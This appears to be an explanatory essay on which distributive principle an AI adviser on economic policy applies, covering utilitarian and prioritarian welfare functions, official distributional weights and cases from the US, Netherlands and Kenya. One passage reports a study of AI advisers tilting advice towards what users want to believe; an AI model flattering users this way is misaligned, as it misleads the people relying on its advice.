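# Which distributive principle should an AI advising on economic policy apply?

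## What an economic adviser needs a distributive principle for

An economic adviser compares policies, such as two tax schedules, or a budget that raises pensions and one that builds housing. In nearly every comparison, some people do better under the first policy and others under the second. To recommend one, the adviser needs a distributive principle, a rule for ranking outcomes by how they spread benefits and burdens among people. Philosophers and economists have argued over these rules for more than two centuries, and governments and ordinary citizens now put economic questions to AI systems. Many of these systems are language models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, which are trained on text and can answer questions and carry out tasks. A system that recommends a policy has ranked the outcomes in some way, even if nobody who built or used it chose a rule. Its default principle is the one it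 applies when neither the user nor the institution has named one.

### Forecasting, converting, ranking

Economic advice has three steps. The adviser forecasts what each policy would do to incomes, prices and jobs, converts those effects into wellbeing (how well each person's life goes), and then ranks the outcomes. In practice people combine these steps in a single claim, such as "This tax cut is good for the country."

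Distributive principles can conflict over a policy such as the American tax and spending law of 2025. The Congressional Budget Office, the non-partisan agency that estimates the effects of legislation for the US Congress, expects the poorest tenth of households to lose about $1,200 a year on average, or 3.1% of their income, largely through lost benefits. It expects the richest tenth to gain about $13,600, or 2.7%, and households in the middle to gain between $800 and $1,200, ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported.

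If a dollar adds the same wellbeing to any life, the gain at the top is about eleven times the loss at the bottom. If equal percentage changes in income matter equally, the loss at the bottom is slightly larger than the gain at the top. The forecast is the same in both cases, and only the conversion from money to wellbeing differs. Evidence on that conversion comes from surveys of life satisfaction and the choices people make about risk, which give some idea of how fast the value of extra money falls as income rises. But two people who accept the percentage rule, and agree on all the numbers that show the gain and loss nearly in balance, may still disagree about whether a loss counts for more when it falls on those who had least.

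Dutch elections offer an unusually clean case because one public office, the government's economic forecasting bureau (CPB), estimates the effects of most of the larger parties' plans. Its *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025) covers ten parties. By CPB's figures, the plans of the VVD, a right-wing liberal party that wanted to freeze social security benefits for two years, would raise the share of people in poverty from 2.8% to 3.5% by 2030. Eric van der Burg, a VVD member of parliament, accepted this. "We are making different choices," DutchNews.nl (2025) quoted him as saying. CPB also estimated that the plans of the left-wing alliance GL-PvdA would lift 170,000 people out of poverty.

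Van der Burg's reply is coherent, because he took the forecast as given and ranked the outcomes differently from his opponents. CPB leaves that ranking to voters. At the previous election, CPB (2023) explained that its calculations show trade-offs and that it does not intend them as voting advice.

In *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau*, the columnist Jaspers (2025) accuses the parties of wallowing in a sham reality created by the bureau, and its forecast for 2030 may be wrong. Better data or a better model could in principle correct the forecast, but no data on poverty could show that Van der Burg is wrong about how much poverty matters relative to his party's other aims. A survey could show what most voters think about that, but to rely on it the adviser would have to assume that majority opinion ought to decide, which is another value judgement.

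Forecasts also involve value judgments. Someone has to decide where to draw the poverty line and whether to report how many people fall below it or how far below it they fall. A benefit cut that hurts only people who are already poor would not change the number of people below the line.

### Three roles for an AI adviser

How much the ranking matters depends on whether the AI system is answering a citizen's question, drafting analysis for a ministry, or allocating the resources itself.

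A citizen who asks a chatbot whether a wealth tax is a good idea rarely mentions a distributive principle, so the answer depends on the chatbot's default principle. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) identifies a further hazard by modelling an AI that knows more than the person it advises and aims both at accuracy and at that person's perceived welfare. Such an AI has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the person would like to believe. People who expect the tilt can discount it, but they still learn less because the advice tracks the facts less closely. The paper concludes that people who underestimate the tilt mistake the AI's attempt to please them for information. On questions of distribution, the easiest way to please users would be to repeat back the principle each of them already holds.

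Ministries have begun to use AI for the drafting role. In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of its Cabinet from January 2026 (The National, 2025). In September 2026 the Cabinet approved a "Cabinet AI Advisor". The official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, describes 32 specialised AI advisors that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each item before the Cabinet and present recommendations. To make a recommendation, the advisors have to weigh financial gains against social harms, but the announcement contains no rule for doing this apart from a reference to national priorities.

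Russia's finance ministry already uses AI to forecast revenue and to review spending requests, according to *От тестов к практике* ("From tests to practice"; Голубничая, 2026). A revenue forecast can be checked against actual revenue within the year, but reviewing spending requests can involve deciding whose need comes first, depending on how much of the review the ministry hands over to AI.

In the allocating role, the AI's ranking affects people directly, with no official in between. Kenya's Social Health Authority, for example, uses a model to set health insurance premiums. More than 80% of Kenyan workers have informal jobs, without tax or employment records, so the authority predicts a household's income from 43 variables, such as the material of the roof, and charges 2.75% of the predicted income, according to Lighthouse Reports' *A new AI system determines healthcare costs in Kenya*.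 Courts have begun to examine such systems. South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting of applicants for a social grant unconstitutional and invalid, and the government has appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

### How a principle gets into the system

The most transparent way to give an AI adviser a distributive principle is to write the principle down. Programmers can give an automated planner an explicit formula to maximise, and anyone who can read the formula can dispute it.

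A language model has no such line of code to inspect. It absorbs its leanings in training, from text and from human feedback on its answers. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked four models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4) to divide the social budget of Spain or Germany among twelve areas of spending. The researchers described each country's problems but set no rule for dividing the money. The models gave pensions an average of 15.3% for Spain and 14.1% for Germany, compared with 40% to 45% in real European budgets. The researchers call this a shared implicit social policy. That seems fair, though a real budget includes pension promises that a government cannot drop overnight, and shares by area of spending reveal little about which people gain. The result is evidence that the models share an unstated leaning, but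 it does not identify the principle behind it.

A distributive principle can also be the by-product of a technical choice, as in Kenya. The premium model there is a linear regression, which fits its predictions to survey data by minimising the total squared error. Roofs and toilets are imperfect clues to income, so the predictions bunch towards the middle, making poor households look richer than they are and rich households look poorer. Lighthouse Reports rebuilt the model from the survey and the formula that the authority disclosed. The rebuilt model overestimated the means of 80% of the poorest households and got 16% right. It underestimated the means of more than 60% of the wealthiest. The authority had withheld the exact weights, so the real figures may differ somewhat, but linear regression is known to pull predictions towards the middle.

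On one insider's account, this was partly the government's choice. David Khaoya, who worked on the system early on, told Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, reporters on the same investigation, that the government preferred to assess the wealthy correctly even if that meant overcharging the poor. A rich person whose bill is too low "will never own up", he said, whereas a poor person whose bill is too high has a reason to contest it. That is a judgement about who should bear the errors, and the government made it while choosing a statistical method. If the rebuilt model is close to the real one, most of the wealthiest households still paid too little. The authority did not answer Lighthouse Reports' detailed questions. People Daily (2026) reported that it said in a public statement in May 2026 that it "notes the concerns".

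*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) finds the same problem well beyond Kenya. Developers typically optimise models for accurate prediction and efficiency, and even the technical fairness criteria they sometimes add contain normative choices.

### From wellbeing to a ranking

Economists write the ranking step as a social welfare function, W(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ), where w₁ is the first person's wellbeing, w₂ is the second person's, and so on. The function assigns each outcome a single number, and outcomes with higher numbers rank higher. The controversy is about which function to use. Utilitarians add up wellbeing, prioritarians give extra weight to gains for the worse off, sufficientarians care most that people reach a threshold of enough, and egalitarians count inequality itself as bad or unjust.

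Each of these formulas compares the wellbeing of different people, and sceptics have long doubted that such comparisons mean anything. No instrument can measure one person's gain against another's loss. But doing without these comparisons limits how an adviser can combine people's preferences. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that if an adviser knows only how each person ranks three or more options, every method of combining those rankings either breaks at least one of a short list of modest conditions or lets one person's ranking always prevail.

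To apply a rule based only on the worst-off person, an adviser has to compare people's levels of wellbeing to find out who is worst off. If the rule adds up wellbeing instead, the adviser has to compare gains and losses, such as whether one person gains more than another loses. People often make both kinds of comparison informally, for instance by asking whether it would be better to be one person in one situation or another person in a different situation. Economists call this thought experiment extended sympathy. Policy analysts usually make the cruder assumption that people with the same income have the same wellbeing.

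A wheelchair user may need much more money than others to live equally well, so the adviser must also choose what to count. It could count income, which is easy to measure but often misleading, or wellbeing, which is closer to what matters but harder to observe. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a third option, capabilities, meaning what a person is really able to do and be, such as eating properly, getting around and taking part in public life.

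An adviser must also decide whose lives count. A finance ministry normally considers the country's present residents, which leaves out foreigners and people not yet born. If it counts households instead of individuals, it cannot tell how a couple shares its money.

### Five options for one country

Suppose a country has four groups of equal size, and its government must choose one of five policies. Each number is the wellbeing score of each person in the group, on a scale that lets us compare both levels and gains. A score of 40 counts as enough.

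| Option | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 9 | 36 | 81 | 100 |
| Targeted | 36 | 36 | 64 | 81 |
| Threshold | 16 | 49 | 49 | 64 |
| Worst-off first | 39 | 39 | 39 | 49 |
| Equal | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The forecasting and conversion are complete here, so every policy's effects are known. Two advisers using this table can still recommend different rows.

Some comparisons are easy because a change makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, after Vilfredo Pareto. Moving from Equal to Targeted is one, since every group scores above 25 under Targeted. So is moving from Equal to Worst-off first. Almost everyone regards such a change as an improvement, though an egalitarian may regret the inequality that comes with it.

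Five options make ten pairs, and the Pareto test ranks only those two. In each of the other eight, a move in either direction makes some group worse off. Going from Targeted to Growth, for example, lowers group A by 27 points, leaves group B unchanged, and raises group C by 17 points and group D by 19.

Real tax and budget decisions mostly resemble those eight pairs. In the late 1930s the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks suggested a way around the difficulty, which was to call a change an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The top and bottom tenths in the American forecast pass this test, because a household at the top could hand over $1,200 and still be $12,400 ahead. But the test doesn't require anyone to make the payment, and without it a household in the poorest tenth is $1,200 a year worse off. An adviser who recommends the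 law on those grounds has already made a distributive choice, by treating a dollar as equally important whoever holds it.

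## The utilitarian rule of adding up wellbeing

Utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill made it famous in Britain, and its social welfare function is the simplest an adviser could use:

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

The utilitarian rule counts each point of wellbeing the same, whoever receives it. With one person from each group in the table of five options, the totals are 226 for Growth, 217 for Targeted, 178 for Threshold, 166 for Worst-off first and 100 for Equal. A utilitarian adviser therefore recommends Growth. Compared with Targeted, Growth gives group A 27 fewer points and groups C and D a combined 36 more. Group A scores 9, far below the 40 that counts as enough, but a utilitarian sees nothing bad in that beyond the 27 lost points.

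### Harsanyi's two arguments

The economist John Harsanyi gave the rule its best-known formal defence, in papers of 1953 and 1955. He first imagined an observer who must choose between societies without knowing whose life in them will be theirs. Harsanyi took moral judgement to be impartial, and he modelled impartiality as an equal chance of being anyone. With n people, the observer has a probability of 1/n of living each life, with that person's tastes. On the standard theory, a rational person facing a gamble multiplies the value of each result by its probability and adds up the products. So the observer values a society at (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)/n, its average wellbeing. If the options have the same number of people, the one with the highest average also has the highest total. Growth averages 56.5 and Targeted 54.25, so the observer prefers Growth.

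John Rawls denied that the observer should assume equal chances, and his own veil of ignorance hides even the odds. Other critics accept the assumption but think a sensible observer might give up 2.25 points of average wellbeing to avoid a one-in-four risk of a life that scores 9. Harsanyi's reply depends on how he measured wellbeing. On his scale, a life scores halfway between two others if a person would be indifferent between having it for certain and tossing a coin for the other two. The scores therefore already include any fear of bad results, and an observer who was also cautious about the scores would count that fear twice. The reply fails if the scores come from somewhere else, such as surveys of life satisfaction.

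The aggregation theorem of 1955 needs no observer. It has three premises:

1. Each person ranks risky prospects by the standard theory, so that a gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of its results.
2. Society, or the adviser acting for it, ranks risky prospects in the same way.
3. If every person is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent too.

Harsanyi proved from these assumptions that society's ranking must follow a weighted sum of individual scores, a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ. The theorem does not specify the weights. Making them equal requires the further assumptions that the adviser is impartial and that scores are comparable between people.

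A coin toss involving two people shows how the premises rule out any concern for inequality. On heads the first person gets 60 and the second gets 20, and on tails they swap. Each faces an average of 40, so by the first premise each is indifferent between the toss and a certain 40. By the third premise, society must then be indifferent between the toss and an outcome where both have 40. By the second premise, the toss is worth the average of its two possible results. An impartial adviser ranks those results equally, so each result must be exactly as good as 40 for both. Anyone who thinks 40 for both is better than 60 and 20 has to reject impartiality or at least one of the premises.

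The economist Peter Diamond rejected the second premise in 1967. Suppose two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided. If it makes no difference to society which of them gets it, the second premise implies that tossing a coin is no better than handing it to the first. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance. Many egalitarians and prioritarians reject the third premise instead. They see no reason why indifference before the toss should settle how good the result is, since everyone knows beforehand that the toss will leave somebody on 20. Amartya Sen and later John Weymark questioned the scores. Harsanyi's numbers represent how people choose between gambles, and someone may dislike risk for reasons that have little to do with how well each possible life would go. In that case, the theorem's sum may not be a sum of wellbeing.

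The third premise looks like the weakest for economic policy. It is plausible when everybody faces the same gamble, but a finance ministry mostly deals with people who already know whether they are at 60 or 20.

### Why utilitarians often favour redistribution

Growth is the best option for the two richest groups, but utilitarians don't always side with the rich. The table shows wellbeing, not money. When a government moves money around, utilitarians often favour the poor, because an extra pound usually adds less to a rich person's life than to a poor person's.

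Economists use the income elasticity, η, to measure how fast the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. In a model that the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025), an American research organisation, calls simple and very common, the wellbeing from one more pound at income y is proportional to y^(−η). If η is 0, an extra pound adds the same wellbeing at any income. If η is 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of their next pound, so equal percentage changes in income matter equally. If η is 2, doubling their income cuts that value to a quarter.

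A distributional weight follows directly. The adviser divides the value of a pound at a person's own income, y^(−η), by its value at the average income, ȳ^(−η):

weight = (ȳ / y)^η

Suppose that the average income is £30,000 and η is 1.3. A household on £15,000 has a weight of 2^1.3, or 2.46, and a household on £60,000 has a weight of 0.41. A policy gives £1,000 to each of the poorer households and takes £2,000 from each of an equal number of the richer ones. Without weights, it loses £1,000 per pair of households. With weights, the gain is worth £2,462 and the loss £812, a net gain of £1,650 per pair. A utilitarian should oppose the policy if η is below 0.5.

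The same arithmetic applies to the American tax and spending law of 2025. The Congressional Budget Office's forecast implies an average income of about $39,000 in the poorest tenth and $504,000 in the richest, a ratio of 13. The richest tenth's gain outweighs the poorest tenth's loss if η is below about 0.95. If η is 1.3, the loss counts for about two and a half times as much as the gain. A full assessment would also have to include the households in between, most of which gain, and whoever eventually pays for the government's extra borrowing.

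The economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution in 1975 to carrying money in a leaky bucket, because people may work less or hide income when taxes rise, and administration costs money. With an η of 1.3, a pound is worth six times as much to the household on £15,000 as to the one on £60,000, so a utilitarian would still approve the transfer if four-fifths of the money were lost. The actual loss has to be estimated as part of the forecast.

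The weight formula is accurate only for small changes, because the value of each further pound falls as the recipient gets richer. If a policy doubled a household's income from £15,000 to £30,000, multiplying the whole gain by 2.46 would value it at about £36,900. Lowering the weight as the household's income rises gives £23,100.

The formula also assumes that everyone gets the same wellbeing from the same income. Sen objected that where this is false, utilitarians may favour the wrong person. Suppose that η is 1, and that a disabled person gets half as much wellbeing as someone else from the same percentage rise in income. An adviser dividing £90,000 between them to maximise the sum would give £30,000 to the disabled person and £60,000 to the other. Utilitarians can point out that equipment or care often does more for a disabled person than the same money does for anyone else, which would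 reverse the result. Where it doesn't, the rule gives less to the person who was already worse off.

### Adding up money instead of wellbeing

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up money rather than wellbeing, though people often mistake it for utilitarianism. Analysts estimate what each affected person would pay to get a benefit or avoid a harm, add up the amounts, and favour the policy if the total is positive. What people would pay depends on how much money they have. Suppose that a city can build a park in one of two districts with equal populations. Residents of the first earn £60,000 and would pay £200 each for it, and residents of the second earn £15,000 and would pay £60. Unweighted cost-benefit analysis favours the first district. The weights above reduce the £200 to £81 and raise the £60 to £148, so a utilitarian would build the park in the second.

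Applicants for American federal funding had long needed to show that their projects' benefits exceeded the costs. *Efficiency vs Welfare in Benefit-Cost Analysis* argues that the old unweighted method of comparing the two could select projects that fail to maximise welfare and are highly inequitable. Similarly, a language model that researchers label utilitarian may only be maximising money.

Many economists defend the unweighted method by arguing that taxes and benefits redistribute more cheaply than roads or safety rules do. On this view, governments should choose the projects that create the most value and compensate the losers through the tax system. This is reasonable for a bridge if the losers are actually compensated. It doesn't help an adviser on taxes and benefits, because redistribution is the policy under review and there is no later stage to correct it.

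### Official weights in Britain and the United States

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the February edition of its manual for assessing spending proposals, gives all British government departments a formula for weighting effects on different income groups. Analysts adjust incomes for household size and make-up, then divide the national median income by the affected group's median income and raise the result to the power 1.3. Weighting is optional, but anyone who uses it must also show the unweighted figures. If a proposal is meant to redistribute, or has very large distributional effects, analysts must estimate its effects on each group's welfare.

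In the same month, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) used a different η, 1.0, to discount future benefits, while listing published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. The discount rate depends partly on how fast the value of money falls with income, because future generations will probably be richer. The Treasury therefore assumed that a pound loses value faster with income among people alive today than between generations.

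An independent review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), proposed ending the mismatch by adopting 1.25 for both uses, within a plausible range of 1 to 1.5. It also found that departments use welfare weights inconsistently and recommended using them routinely. The University of York (2026) reported in November that ministers had accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The update notes on the web page that hosts the manual, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), describe the revision of 28 October 2026 as a change to discounting and do not mention welfare weights.

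Lowering η from 1.3 to 1.25 would make little difference, since the weight at half the median income would fall from 2.46 to 2.38. Varying η across its full range matters much more for the very poor. At a fifth of the median income, the weight is 5 if η is 1 and about 11 if η is 1.5.

The meaning of the exponent also matters. Freeman and Groom distinguish the elasticity used for discounting from the "inequality aversion" used in welfare weights, but they call the two conceptually similar and recommend one value for simplicity. A strict utilitarian has to keep the two separate, because how much wellbeing people get from extra money is a factual matter. If the exponent also includes society's dislike of inequality, the adviser is giving extra weight to the wellbeing of the worse off, as a prioritarian would.

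The United States adopted distributional weights and then dropped them. In 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, revised Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis. The final version, issued that November, kept the draft's recommendations on distributional weighting (Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Agencies could choose whether to weight a group's gains and losses (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*). The weight was the ratio of the national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power 1.4, so a group with half the national median income had a weight of 2.64.

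*Distributional Weights Should Be Dropped from the Draft Circular A-4* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023) first objects that weighting could cause large losses in efficiency. That is true if efficiency means total money, but a utilitarian would accept such a loss whenever total wellbeing rises.

*Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* raises a harder problem about policies that reduce the risk of death. Suppose that people's willingness to pay for safety rises in proportion to income. Someone on half the median income would pay half as much as the median person for the same reduction in risk. A weight of 2.64 would raise that to 1.32 times the median person's amount, so saving the poorer person would count for about a third more than saving the person on the median income. The two lives count equally only if willingness to pay for safety rises with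 income at exactly the rate that the weights fall. OMB assumed that it does, which the article disputes on empirical grounds.

In January 2025, President Trump's deregulation order, Executive Order 14192, directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version, under which agencies describe distributional effects separately, without weighting them. The White House list of memoranda shows that in April 2025 OMB also rescinded and reinstated Circular A-94, the companion guidance for public spending. The order contained no new estimate of η. A language model trained on the large literature about the 2023 circular could easily describe its weights as current American practice.

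Even with an agreed η, the adviser must know who finally receives a benefit. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) examines how benefits pass from one market into another. If a faster train lets landlords near the station raise rents, part of the passengers' gain goes to the landlords. An analyst who applied the passengers' weight to the whole gain would overstate the benefit to poorer people.

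### The separateness of persons

Rawls's most famous objection, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." A person can reasonably accept an hour at the dentist in exchange for years without toothache, because the same person has the pain and the benefit. But when a government moves from Targeted to Growth, group A loses 27 points and other people gain 36, so nobody experiences both the loss and the gain that make up the net gain of 9. Robert Nozick made a similar point in 1974, arguing that there is no social entity that undergoes a sacrifice for its own good, only different individuals with their own lives.

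The objection applies to Harsanyi's observer, who treats a whole society as a gamble that one person faces. A good chance of 100 can make up for a single gambler's risk of 9, but in the actual society, the person on 9 gets nothing from the fact that they might have been someone else.

Utilitarians reply that they add up gains and losses because each person's wellbeing matters equally, not because they think of society as a single person. They also point out that every rule for practical policy lets some people's gains outweigh other people's losses. An adviser who refused all such trade-offs would be left with the Pareto test and could seldom recommend anything.

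This is a good answer to the objection in its broadest form. It works less well against a narrower version about adding up small gains, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon and others have developed. Utilitarianism justifies taking 27 points from one person if 2,701 others each gain a hundredth of a point, even though none of them would notice the gain. Scanlon instead compares people one at a time to find who has the strongest complaint. Each member of group A would be 27 points worse off under Growth than under Targeted, while the largest loss from choosing Targeted instead is 19 points, for each member of group D. Scanlon's method therefore favours Targeted, and Growth is better only if the gains of C and D are added together.

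Utilitarians answer that the number of people affected has to matter at some point, since most people would rather save five lives than one. They add that a policy that ruins a few people to enrich many slightly will rarely maximise wellbeing in practice, because extra money does less for the rich. Both points are fair, but the second is a prediction about typical cases. The scores in the table are fixed, and leaving group A on 9 still maximises their sum.

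### Summing as an AI default

The sum is unusually easy to check compared with other principles an AI adviser could use by default. A user can see what each group gains or loses and redo the addition by hand. The sum also fits tools that governments already have. Tax models forecast changes in income for each group, and the adviser only has to multiply those changes by weights. HM Treasury asks analysts for switching values, the values at which an assumption would change a recommendation. An AI adviser could report one for η. For the American law, the switching value would be about 0.95, which the user could compare with the British review's plausible range of 1 to 1.5.

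The weights are only as accurate as the income data. Kenya's health insurance model appears to overestimate the means of most of the poorest households. If a planner used predictions like those, a household with half the average income that the model placed at the average would get a weight of 1 instead of 2.46. Its losses would then count for less than half of what they should. Small errors can also change which option wins. If group D's score under Growth were 90 instead of 100, Growth's total would drop to 216 and Targeted would win by a point. An adviser that reported only the winning option would hide how close the totals were.

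A system built to maximise wellbeing could also end up maximising money, because money is what the data record. Publishing η and the weights would make that easy to spot, but it would not address the objection of a user who accepts every wellbeing score in the table and still thinks that a point matters more when it goes to group A than to group D.

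## The prioritarian rule of extra weight for the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a gain in wellbeing counts for more the worse off its recipient is. The philosopher Derek Parfit made it famous in a 1991 lecture. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995) begins with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit put the healthy child's wellbeing at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child's at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb.

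A utilitarian picks the suburb because its total is higher, 34 points to 30. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the second child, even though the treatment brings a smaller benefit, and he called moving to the city an egalitarian decision. Parfit pointed out that someone could choose the city without caring about equality. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe because of the altitude, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, a prioritarian helps the second child because that child's life is going badly, and would have the same reason to help if no healthier sibling existed. A prioritarian therefore sees nothing good in a disaster that harms the better-off and helps nobody.

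An adviser that has to rank budgets needs a number for how much extra weight to give the worse off. Parfit admitted that prioritarianism doesn't settle this, writing, "We must simply use our judgement."

### A formula with one adjustable number

The usual formula comes from the economist Anthony Atkinson, who devised it in 1970 to measure income inequality. Applied to wellbeing, it is:

W = [w₁^(1−γ) + w₂^(1−γ) + … + wₙ^(1−γ)] / (1−γ)

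The priority parameter, γ, sets how strongly the formula favours the worse off. At 0 it gives the utilitarian sum. At 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists add up the logarithms of the scores instead. Above 1, each term in the brackets shrinks as wellbeing rises, but the formula then divides by a negative number, so the total still rises with wellbeing. An extra point for someone at wellbeing w adds w^(−γ) to the total. If γ is 0.5, a point adds a third of a unit when it goes to someone at 9 and a tenth when it goes to someone at 100.

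The priority parameter, γ, resembles the income elasticity, η, but η describes how income turns into wellbeing, and γ describes how wellbeing turns into moral value. Suppose that wellbeing rises with the square root of income, so that η is 0.5. An extra pound then adds twice as much wellbeing for a household on £15,000 as for one on £60,000. The poorer household also has half the wellbeing, so if γ is 1, each point it gains counts double. Together, these effects make its extra pound four times as important. A utilitarian who thought that η was 1 would reach the same figure with no priority for the worse off, so we can't tell whether an adviser is prioritarian or utilitarian just from how it weighs money.

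The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism is distinct from utilitarianism. An adviser could take the square root of every score, call the results "wellbeing" and add them up as a utilitarian would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) replies that a measure of wellbeing has to be plausible in its own right, not adjusted to fit a moral rule. If the square roots measured wellbeing, a rise in the original score from 9 to 16 would be as large a benefit as a rise from 81 to 100. That might be true of some lives, but it is a claim about how well they go, and the adviser should settle it before choosing γ.

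### Where the recommendation changes

At a γ of 0.5, the adviser can add up square roots, since the division at the end doubles every total without changing the order. Targeted comes first with 6 + 6 + 8 + 9 = 29, ahead of Growth, the utilitarian's choice, with 3 + 6 + 9 + 10 = 28. Threshold scores 26, Worst-off first 25.7 and Equal 20.

Growth and Targeted each have a group at 36 and a group at 81, and the formula ignores which group is which. The choice between them therefore depends on whether Growth's 9 and 100 are better than Targeted's 36 and 64. The adviser recommends Growth if γ is below about 0.21, Targeted from there up to about 6.85, and Worst-off first above that. It does not recommend Threshold or Equal at any value of γ.

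The upper switching point requires extreme priority for the worse off. Moving from Targeted to Worst-off first gives groups A and B 3 points each, but takes 25 from group C and 32 from group D. To approve that, an adviser has to count a point for someone at 36 about 258 times as much as a point for someone at 81. The lower switching point, a γ of 0.21, requires very little priority, since it makes a point for someone at 9 worth about 1.7 times as much as a point for someone at 100.

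### Asking how much may leak

Few people have an opinion about an exponent, so economists ask about transfers instead. They start from the Pigou–Dalton principle, which holds that moving some of a good from a person with more of it to a person with less is an improvement. *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice* (Adler 2013) requires the transfer to be "non-leaky", meaning that one person gains exactly what the other loses, and not to reverse the two people's ranking. A utilitarian is indifferent to such a transfer of wellbeing, while anyone with a γ above 0 favours it.

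To find out how far above 0 someone's γ is, the questioner asks how much of a transfer they would accept losing on the way. Suppose that Anna's wellbeing is 40 and Ben's is 80, and that a policy would take one point from Ben to benefit Anna. Because Ben has twice Anna's wellbeing, a small gain to her counts 2^γ times as much as an equal loss to him. Someone who would accept losing at most half of the point therefore has a γ of 1.

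| γ | Weight on Anna's gain relative to Ben's loss | Share that may leak away | Option recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | Growth |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 7% | Growth |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 29% | Targeted |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | Targeted |
| 2 | 4 | 75% | Targeted |
| 7 | 128 | 99% | Worst-off first |

The question has to be about wellbeing. If it were about money, as in Okun's leaky bucket, the answer would mix γ with η.

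Nagel's example of the family is another way to test a value of γ. With Parfit's numbers, the formula favors moving to the city only if γ is above about 1.9. If someone feels sure that the family should move to the city but would let no more than half of Ben's point be lost, no value of γ fits both answers, and they have to revise one of them or use a different formula. Parfit warned that his figures looked more precise than they were.

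The answers also depend on where the wellbeing scale starts. If we add 100 to every score in the table, a utilitarian still prefers Growth by 9 points. But at a γ of 0.5, the prioritarian's choice switches from Targeted to Growth, because 109 is proportionally much closer to 200 than 9 is to 100. The Atkinson formula therefore needs a meaningful zero, and it doesn't work for lives that score below it. An alternative, the Kolm–Pollak formula, depends on the absolute gap between two people instead of the ratio, so moving the zero has no effect. But a gap of 10 points then matters equally whether it is between 5 and 15 or between 85 and 95.

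### Prioritarian weights in policy analysis

In Adler and Norheim's collection *Prioritarianism in Practice*, several researchers applied the formulas to tax, health, education, climate and the COVID-19 pandemic. In the tax simulations, replacing the utilitarian sum with a formula that gave even fairly low priority to the worse off tended to change the best marginal tax rates significantly.

The studies of deadly risks compared the prioritarian formula with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which is biased towards the rich. The utilitarian sum reduces that bias but doesn't remove it, because a richer person who dies loses more wellbeing. The prioritarian formula cancels or reverses the bias if γ is high enough. Prioritarians also give extra weight to protecting the young, because people who die young have the shortest lives.

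Giving more priority to the worse off can weaken the case for strict climate policy. If the economy keeps growing, future generations will be richer than people today, so raising γ makes the harm from a tonne of carbon count for less. The chance of a climate catastrophe complicates this, because people living through one might be worse off than anyone alive today.

Governments have rarely used the formulas, but health systems have borrowed the idea. In 2014, a group advising the World Health Organization recommended considering priority for the worse off alongside cost-effectiveness and protection from medical bills. When deciding which treatments to fund, Norway and the Netherlands have compared the health of the people who would receive them with that of other patients. Neither method requires a value for γ.

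### What surveys find

For *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 people in the UK in April 2025, with quotas for age, sex and political party, and analysed 297 responses. Participants read descriptions of five lives that differed in work, relationships and fitness. Their median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10.

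They then made two sets of choices. In one, they imagined a medical decision about their own life, between a certain result and a gamble that could turn out better or worse. In the other, they acted as a policymaker choosing between the same result for everybody and a policy that would help some people and harm others. They knew the policy would affect them too, but not whether it would help or harm them. The gambles began with a one-in-two chance of the worse result, and each time someone refused, that chance fell, to as low as one in a million.

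Excluding gambles that involved death, 87% of participants were averse to inequality in society and 79% to risk in their own lives. Cooper and colleagues report that 73% were more averse to the inequality than to the personal risk, although this figure appears to include ties, based on the heading in their results table. Aversion to inequality was not significantly related to political views.

The survey didn't estimate γ, but its results can be roughly converted into one. When the alternatives were a life rated 6 for everyone and a mixture of 8s and 4s, the median participant gave the drop from 6 to 4 about six times as much weight as the rise from 6 to 8. The Atkinson formula produces the same ratio when γ is about 5. Because the survey offered no odds between one in five and one in ten, any γ from about 4 to 6 would fit. Targeted remains the recommended option in the table of five across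 that range.

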